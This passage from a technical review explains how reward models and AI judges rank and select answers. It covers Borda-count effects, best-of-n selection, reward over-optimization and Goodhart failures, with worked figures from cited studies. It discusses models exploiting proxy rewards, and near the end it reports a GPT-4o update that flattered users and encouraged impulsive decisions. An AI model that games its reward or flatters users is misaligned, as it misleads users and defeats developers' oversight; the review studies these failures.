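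Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training with the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers. Suppose that 60% of annotators want a short answer and 40% want a moderate amount of detail:

| Answer | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Borda count |
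|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Long | 3 | 2 | 0.20 |

The reward model ranks the medium answer first, the short one second and the long one third, although 60% of annotators prefer the short answer to the medium one and nobody holds that overall order. If the developer removed the long answer from the training data, the short answer would come first, so the order of the top two depends on an answer that nobody thinks is best.

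The majority could also make the short answer win by falsely claiming to prefer the long answer to the medium one, which would lower the medium answer's Borda count to 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues use existing results on voting to show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can learn any set of scores, and training pairs drawn evenly from all the answers. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The medium answer might be a good compromise, but its high score doesn't mean that most people would choose it.

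Siththaranjan and colleagues also treat random error as a kind of hidden context. A reward model's training data usually doesn't record who made each choice. To tell random error from firm differences in preference, a developer would have to identify the annotators and preferably ask them again.

### Which findings allow for range restriction?

Several of the clearest falls in agreement are about as large as range restriction predicts. In the Infinity-Chat data, the best reward model's correlation with human preferences fell from 0.40 on all pairs to 0.21 on the closest 60%. If preference differences follow a bell curve and those pairs have the smallest differences, their spread is 46% of the original, and the range-restriction formula predicts a correlation of 0.20. This check is rough because the researchers selected pairs by how many annotators called the answers similar, but it suggests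 that range restriction accounts for nearly all of the fall.

The NeurIPS experiment gives a similar result. If the two committees' opinions of each paper follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.56 between them reproduces how often they disagreed about accepted papers. With that correlation, they should have had six or seven talks and spotlights in common. They had three, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

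Other comparisons avoid the problem because the answers stay the same and only the evaluators or their instructions change.

| Finding | Is the range of quality held fixed? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| People agree less about two summaries from one model than about a model's summary and a person's | No | Close pairs are harder |
| AI judges agree less about the answers of stronger writers | No | Possibly only that those answers vary less |
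| Summary metrics disagree in the top third | Yes, by using bands of equal width | The top is no worse than other narrow bands |
| Reward models agree more often on the best of 64 summaries if they share pretraining | Yes, the summaries are the same | Pretraining causes some of the disagreement |
| AI judges agree more when they share a rubric | Yes, the answers are the same | Different standards cause some of the disagreement |
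| AI judges have stable but different weights | Yes, the pairs are the same | Different priorities cause some of the disagreement |

The last three findings are good evidence of systematic disagreement, but only the one about pretraining concerns the choice of a single best answer. None of them compares the best answers with an equally narrow band of mediocre ones. Researchers have made that comparison for summary metrics, and the results were not consistently worse at the top. To run the same test on reward models and AI judges, they would need many answers to each prompt, human ratings precise enough to sort them into bands of equal width, and repeated judgements of the same pairs to separate random error from stable differences.

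## What is lost when a system picks the single highest-scored answer?

A system that keeps the highest-scored of several answers will often miss the best one, but the answer it keeps may be almost as good. The loss depends mainly on how well scores track quality among answers to the same prompt, and on whether the evaluator badly overrates a few unusual answers.

### Why missing the best answer can cost little

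Suppose that quality and score are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of *r* among the answers to a prompt. An answer with score *s* then has an expected quality of *rs*, because a very high score is partly luck. Write $m_n$ for the average highest value in *n* draws from a bell curve. The highest of *n* scores averages $m_n$, so:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality of the pick}] = r \, m_n$$

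The best answer has an average quality of $m_n$ and a random answer averages 0, so choosing with the evaluator gives a share *r* of the possible gain for any *n*.

| Answers sampled | Quality of the best | Quality of the pick, *r* = 0.8 | Quality of the pick, *r* = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.68 |

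With 16 answers and a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and true quality, the evaluator picks the best answer less than half the time. Its pick still averages 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the best, because when it misses, it usually picks another good answer. The correlation is below 0.8 among the top few answers because of range restriction, but the 1.41 average already accounts for that.

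The loss here is measured in units of the spread of quality among answers to one prompt. If a model's answers are nearly alike, that spread is small, so there is little to gain from selection or to lose by choosing badly.

A system that misses the best answer loses more quality when that answer is much better than the others. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74, so a judge that always picked the second-best answer would do worse than chance.

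### A decent overall correlation and a poor choice

Landesberg also measured how much of the possible gain an AI judge captures in practice. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. Three answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, two of them generated with the same instructions, and the fourth came from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference labels from an earlier project.

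Across all answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, but among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge captured 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts make up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is then a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

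$$r_{\text{overall}} = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, agreement about the ranking of answers to the same prompt contributes only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good answers. A judge with the same spread of scores could order each prompt's four answers at random and still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

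Ties make it harder to pick a single best answer. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, while the labels tied in 16%. Landesberg reports that at least two answers shared the top score for 99% of prompts, so the system had to choose between them at random. The judge therefore mostly removed weaker answers. Some of the ties may be correct, since two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions.

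The same judge looks much better when one candidate answer is terrible. When Landesberg included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured share of the gain rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the four ordinary answers.

Five other judges scored the answers to 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
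|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

In every row, the captured share is within about 6 percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, as the formula predicts. This holds even for judges that tie on more than half of pairs, probably because ties also lower the within-prompt correlation.

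Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This threshold is only a rough guide. In the same analysis, Landesberg estimates that a correlation of 0.17 is enough to capture 25% of the gain, but GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and captured 21%.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help much, because any transformation that preserves their order also preserves the winner. When Landesberg recalibrated the five judges this way, the share of the gain fell by an average of 0.3 points. Also adjusting for answer length broke ties, which raised the share by 2.6 points, but the judges then ordered fewer pairs correctly.

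The share of the gain depends only on which answer wins. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise a similar measure because a reward model can score perfectly while misordering all the other answers. The objection is fair if a developer wants the scores for training, but a best-of-*n* system discards the other answers.

### How reliable are the labels?

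The study's single author took the reference labels as given. The labels appear to come from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which describes the same five kinds of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. The labels in that paper are single scores from GPT-5, not votes by Arena users.

The version of GPT-5 that produced those labels is also the one Landesberg names as the judge. If both descriptions are right, the correlation of 0.27 measures how well GPT-5 agrees with itself. GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, would also match GPT-5's labels better than GPT-5 does, which would be odd. The 21% figure is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of how well GPT-5 chooses.

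Random error in the labels would also make any judge look worse. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were noise, even a perfect judge would capture only about 71% of the apparent gain, because part of the lead of the answer with the highest label would be due to noise.

A smaller test avoids these problems by using 512 maths prompts with 32 answers each, all marked correct or incorrect. The within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and the judge captured 30% of the possible gain. This supports the general finding without using a model's ratings as the ground truth, although telling right answers from wrong ones differs from choosing among good ones.

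### Asking for comparisons instead of scores

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell which is better. Landesberg tested this by asking GPT-5 to compare the answers in 7,000 pairs directly, with ties allowed. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

GPT-5 had given equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs whose labels differed. When it compared the answers directly, it chose the one with the better label in 78.5% of these pairs, so many of the earlier ties had hidden real differences. Its accuracy was 66.3% where the labels were close and 94.1% where they were far apart.

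The fair comparison for the 61.2% is the 21.1% that scoring achieved on the same 7,000 pairs, not the 21.0% from the main test. The 61.2% comes from choosing between two answers rather than four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which GPT-5 rejected almost every time.

The evidence for choosing among four answers is mixed. Landesberg first combined whatever comparisons were available for 3,741 prompts, which raised the captured share from 20.7% to 51.3%. But hardly any of these prompts had all six comparisons that four answers require. Two stricter tests collected all six:

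| Judge | Prompts | Gain captured by scoring | Gain captured by comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all pairs did worse with both judges and used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and Landesberg doesn't explain why scoring with GPT-5 captured 79.8% of the gain here but only 21.0% in the main test. Direct comparison seems promising for two answers, but these tests don't show that it improves best-of-4 selection.

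The most realistic test, which is also the smallest, draws all its candidates from one model, as best-of-*n* systems usually do. Landesberg sampled four answers from Llama 3.3 70B for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with labels from GPT-5.2, but it captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The true share could be much higher, because the test used so few prompts.

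### Keeping the best answers from many prompts

Score differences between prompts don't affect best-of-*n* sampling, but they matter when a developer filters a dataset. Suppose one prompt's answers score 4 and 3 and another's score 2 and 1. A filter that keeps the top two answers overall takes both from the first prompt. If the reward model added 4 points to every score for the second prompt, the filter would take both from the second, although the best answer to each prompt would not change. Standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't constrain these offsets.

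In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how much this matters by training small reward models on answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences in rating between its answers, while another learned only the differences. They then used each model to keep the top 30% of answers from 1,123 new prompts.

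At the larger of two model sizes, the version trained only on differences ordered answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% versus 75.3%), but the answers it kept were rated 0.12 points lower on average. A developer who chose between these models by within-prompt accuracy would have picked the worse one for filtering.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also removed prompt-level information from the scores of six existing reward models by generating extra answers to each prompt and subtracting their average score from every candidate's score. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Answers selected using the original scores had averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

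They then estimated that the original scores could have gained 0.36 to 0.48 points from a better choice of how many answers to keep from each prompt, without changing any ranking within a prompt. Correcting those rankings would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. These figures probably overstate what any filter could achieve, because they were calculated as if each answer's single human rating were its true quality.

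The developer may want more than a higher average rating. Subtracting the prompt averages shifted selections from prompts with highly rated answers towards prompts with poorly rated ones. Someone who wants difficult prompts in a training set might accept a lower average rating to include them.

### When more candidates make the result worse

In the bell-curve formula, a larger *n* always helps, even if the evaluator is poor. But it may not help if the evaluator greatly overrates a rare kind of answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is useless but always gets the top score. Best-of-4 sampling then picks a useless answer 0.4% of the time, but this rises to 9.5% with 100 candidates and 63% with 1,000. An ordinary test on a few hundred answers could easily miss the problem.

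Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe this trade-off mathematically. They compare the expected quality of best-of-*n* sampling with that of any better way of answering the prompt, and prove that, up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most:

$$\frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Here *R* is the highest possible quality, and ε is the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on answers from the original language model. *C* measures how rare the better answers are. If the better method always gives an answer that the language model produces one time in 100, *C* is 100. The bound applies once *n* is somewhat larger than *C*.

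The first term falls as *n* grows because the sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises because picking the highest score can favor answers that the reward model scores too highly. Best-of-*n* sampling makes any particular answer at most *n* times as likely as before, so it multiplies the average squared error by at most *n* and the typical error by at most √*n*.

The bound is lowest when *n* is roughly $(RC/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, ignoring the logarithm. Making the reward model's typical error eight times smaller would make the best *n* about four times larger and the bound about four times lower. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall does grow in proportion to √*n*, again ignoring logarithms. These are worst cases, and a reward model whose errors are bell-shaped and unrelated to quality would not behave this way.

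The decline also occurs in practice. Huang and colleagues used one reward model to choose among several language models' answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As *n* increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

One proposed method chooses at random among the high-scoring answers instead of always taking the top one. It discards answers that score below a threshold and picks each remaining answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold. An answer 2 points above the threshold is only twice as likely to be chosen as an answer 1 point above it, so a single badly overrated answer has less influence. A setting β controls how cautious the method is. For any fixed β, the guaranteed quality doesn't fall as the number of candidate answers *n* grows, and with the best β the guarantee is as strong as any method can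 achieve, up to a constant factor.

The best β depends on *C* and ε, which developers usually don't know. Choosing *n* in best-of-*n* sampling is hard for the same reason, but with the new method, developers can at least add more candidates without weakening the guarantee.

### Choosing a top model

Choosing the best language model should be easier than choosing the best answer, because errors on individual answers average out over many prompts. Landesberg and Narayan found that raw average scores from GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap judge, ranked pairs of their five systems correctly 91% of the time. But averaging can't reliably show which of two almost equally good systems is better.

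*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that studied best-of-*n* sampling) tests how easily the top model on a leaderboard can change. Chatbot Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes to give each language model a score, then ranks the models by score. The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking. The table shows how many removals were enough to change the leader.

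| Ranking | Judged by | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
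| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Unexpected results like these have the most influence on scores in the Bradley–Terry model. A loss with a predicted probability of 5% has almost twice the influence of a loss in an even match.

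The researchers searched for these two votes as a worst case, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The result does show that the top two models were practically tied, so the votes give almost no evidence about which one people prefer. The data come from the GPT-4 era, and the current leaders may be further apart or closer together.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. A simpler explanation may be that MT-Bench has only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different developers rather than being versions of the same model. This would fit their finding that rankings are more fragile when scores are closer. The basketball result also suggests that fragile first places are common in this kind of ranking, whoever does the judging.

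Someone who just wants a good chatbot loses very little, on average, by choosing the worse of two nearly tied models. They can lose more if they have a particular use in mind, because two models with the same overall score may differ on the prompts that matter to them.

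## What happens when training pushes outputs towards the highest scores?

Training a language model towards the answers that a reward model scores highest usually makes its answers better at first. If training continues long enough, the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. Best-of-*n* sampling has the same weakness, but it makes any given answer at most *n* times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a flaw that earns high scores can go from very rare to very common.

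### A reward model in place of people

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements to draw precise curves would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these labels.

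They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose and later fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, two simple formulas fit the change in the gold score, *R*:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. Broadly, *a* describes how fast quality improves at first, and *b* describes how fast the improvement fades. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so quality peaked later and higher.

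In the best-of-*n* formula, quality peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, quality returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. A model trained somewhat past the peak is therefore worse than it was at the peak, but still better than it was before training.

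Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula can't be right at very small distances, because its slope there is infinite.

Several of the other findings concern the KL divergence:

- Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.
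- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not raise the quality available at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The experiment can't detect errors in the gold reward model. If InstructGPT's labellers preferred answers that only looked correct, the gold model probably learned the same preference, and the experiment counts those answers as good. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models' scores are substantially correlated with one another, so the results might not carry over to human judges. The proxies and the gold model were all GPT-3 models, and errors they shared would make over-optimization look milder than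 it is.

### How much optimization the data can support

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO). Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the GPT-4-judged win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

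Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but they did not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They suppose that the qualities of the possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain in quality from training is at most:

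$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the KL divergence from the original model, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The formula combines two limits. First, very good answers are rare, so a model that stays close to the original can't produce them often. Second, the data covers at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt, so training can't reliably find anything better than the best of those.

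The smaller limit applies. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model has no guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimization. Doubling the data increases the logarithm by only about 0.7, so it justifies only that much more KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on *M* comparisons, with *M* between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they found the number of samples at which best-of-*n* sampling got the highest gold score. The gain at this peak was nearly linear in √(log *M*), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, though for the smallest proxy log *M* fitted almost as well. Either way, the returns diminish quickly, since raising *M* from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log *M*) by only 40%.

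The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, roughly as often as two people disagree about chatbot answers. But human disagreement isn't all random, and this test doesn't cover biases that every annotator shares.

The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, but developers train reward models to generalise to such answers. The close fit is therefore better evidence for the formula than the proof is. Developers also can't use the experiment's method of choosing when to stop, because they have no gold score with which to find where quality peaks.

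### Which mistakes do the most damage?

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues examine where in the ranking a proxy's errors matter most. They measure true quality on a uniform scale from 0 to 1, so an answer with quality 0.9 is better than 90% of the answers the model wrote before training. The proxy uses the same scale but can assign scores to the wrong answers.

With ideal reinforcement learning, which weights each answer by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ (a smaller β means a weaker KL penalty), the average true quality after training is:

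$$\frac{1}{Z}\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du$$

In this formula, *u* is a proxy score, *q*(*u*) is the true quality of the answer that receives it, and *Z* is a constant that makes the weights add up to one. The KL divergence depends only on β, because rearranging the scores doesn't change how often each score occurs. This allows a fair comparison between good and bad proxies.

The table applies the formula to four proxies:

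- The perfect proxy scores every answer at its true quality.
- The second proxy reverses the top tenth, so the best answer scores 0.9 and an answer at the 90th percentile scores 1.
- The third proxy has the top tenth right and reverses everything below it.
- The fourth proxy puts the worst 1% of answers at the very top and otherwise keeps the correct order.

| β | KL divergence | Perfect proxy | Top tenth reversed | All but the top tenth reversed | Worst 1% ranked first |
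|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.642 | 0.815 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.842 | 0.779 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.974 | 0.597 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.368 |

Reversing the top tenth causes mild over-optimization. As β shrinks, quality peaks at about 0.925, when β is just under 0.04, and then falls. As β approaches zero, the model almost always gives the answer that the proxy scores highest, which is at the 90th percentile of true quality. Quality can't end up below that because every answer in the proxy's top tenth is also in the true top tenth. The first figure in that column is below 0.9 only because, with weak training, the model still gives many answers from outside the top tenth.

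Quality can fall sharply only if the proxy makes bigger mistakes. Reversing the top half instead of the top tenth would let quality fall towards 0.5. Promoting a few terrible answers is worse, as the last column shows. The proxy in that column misplaces only one answer in a hundred and still orders 98% of pairs correctly, so it would probably do very well on a benchmark. But with β at 0.01, the trained model is worse than the original, whose average quality is 0.5.

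Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide training. The third proxy supports this, since quality reaches 0.974 at β = 0.02 even though the proxy is wrong about nine-tenths of the answers.

The fourth proxy fails even though it orders the best answers perfectly. The exponential weight in the formula depends on the proxy score, not on true quality, so it matters most that the answers with the highest scores are good. A proxy can rank excellent answers correctly and still give a terrible answer the top score. Confusing an excellent answer with a great one does much less harm.

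The theorem also assumes that equally good answers always get the same score, but real reward models rarely behave that way. It assumes a single measure of quality too. Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that when users' objectives differ, training towards one fixed objective also makes the model less able to serve the others.

### Errors unrelated to quality

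According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use an earlier classification of the ways this can happen, and two of its categories are especially relevant here.

Regressional Goodhart happens when the proxy score is true quality plus random noise, so the highest scores are partly luck, as in the bell-curve model of best-of-*n* sampling. If quality and noise both follow bell curves with the same variance, quality rises by half a point for every extra point of score. Because quality keeps rising with the score, this kind of regressional Goodhart can't explain the downturn in the gold score.

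Extremal Goodhart happens when training moves the language model towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality no longer holds. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model may then write answers that are much too long. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the downturn, though their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

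Collecting new human judgements as training proceeds should help with extremal Goodhart, because the reward model learns from the answers the language model now writes. If a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of *bd* log *k*, assuming *a* and *b* stay the same at every stage. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become too short.

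Random noise can do more damage if very large errors are not rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true quality plus an error and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above *t* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function as *t* grows. A bell curve does not meet this condition, so it is called light-tailed.

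A KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*². An error above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million answers, and such errors average 20,000. If a model gives one of these answers once in every 1,000, its average score rises by about 20 points, but its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.011. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in every 100,000, it gains the same 20 points at a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.011 could raise the average score by at most 0.15 points.

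Almost all of the model's answers stay the same in this example, so their average quality hardly changes while their average score rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed errors, some models have an arbitrarily high score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model but are no better than it. Strengthening the KL penalty doesn't prevent this outcome, which they call catastrophic Goodhart, because the gain in score can always outweigh the penalty.

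If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty provably makes average quality rise without limit.

The proof of catastrophic Goodhart shows that such models exist, not that training would produce them. In the example, reinforcement learning would first have to sample an answer that occurs once in 100 million. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would grow together. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Other collapses can still happen with a bounded reward, as with the proxy that promoted the worst 1% of answers but never gave a score above 1.

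Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. The models' scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Starling's scores for a chatbot's answers roughly followed a bell curve, while its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

Ordinary samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that Starling would score very highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would produce more than 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about the two reward models they tested, but those models are small by current standards. Kwa and colleagues also expect that errors in practice depend on quality, so the favourable theorem may not apply even where tails are light.

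### Which reward models produce better language models?

The surest way to evaluate a reward model is to train a language model with it and ask people what they think of the result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with nine reward models that were popular or ranked highly on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scored answer became the chosen answer in a training pair, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one.

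The researchers then used DPO to train one copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine copies and three ordinary Llama models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
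| None (the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no detectable improvement, although each made 8,000 selections, taking the answer it scored highest out of 16 each time. One of the four, Nemotron, was by far the largest reward model in the test. On Chatbot Arena's usual scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst results means that people would prefer the better model about 56% of the time.

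Frick and colleagues then looked for a cheaper test that would have predicted these results. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy, which is how often a reward model preferred the same answer in a pair as people did. Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no relationship with the results, and RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with them.

The two correlations compared how a reward model and people ranked 20 language models, while accuracy measured how often they agreed on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Athene-RM-70B agreed with people on 67% of individual pairs, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. As with AI judges, averaging hides errors on individual answers. Training uses the individual answers, so it makes sense that accuracy on pairs was the better guide.

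A reward model's accuracy on its weaker kinds of prompt predicted the results better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

These correlations come from nine reward models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96, and one near zero with a true value from about −0.66 to 0.66. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one probably did well partly by luck. The evidence that a high RewardBench score was not enough is stronger than the evidence that pairwise accuracy is the right test.

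Even perfect pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee efficient reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the size of the differences between scores also matters. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's own answers to a prompt. If *y* and *y′* are two such answers, drawn independently:

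$$\text{reward variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The further an answer's score exceeds the average, the more reinforcement learning raises its probability. If every likely answer has almost the same score, the model barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, so developers need to put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

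A reward model can order every pair of answers correctly and still train a language model very slowly if the scores are too close together, because accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores. A less accurate reward model can work better. Suppose one gives the best of 100 answers a much higher score than the rest but reverses the order of the other 99. It orders only 2% of pairs correctly, but training against it still leads towards the best answer.

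Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model can differ from one language model to another. A reward model may clearly separate a weak language model's answers but give nearly identical scores to a strong one's answers. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy with high reward variance worked better than training on the true reward.

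High variance in reward scores may come from real differences in quality or from large score gaps between equally good answers. In the second case, the model quickly learns to prefer something irrelevant, so high variance isn't good in itself. Low variance slows both improvement and over-optimization.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Frick and colleagues trained with DPO, using only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The size of the gap between the scores couldn't affect training, so their experiment couldn't have shown an effect of reward variance. They also warn that other training methods may require different things from a reward model.

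### Reward signals in ChatGPT

Companies rarely describe how reward signals affect the products they release, but OpenAI has done so twice. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

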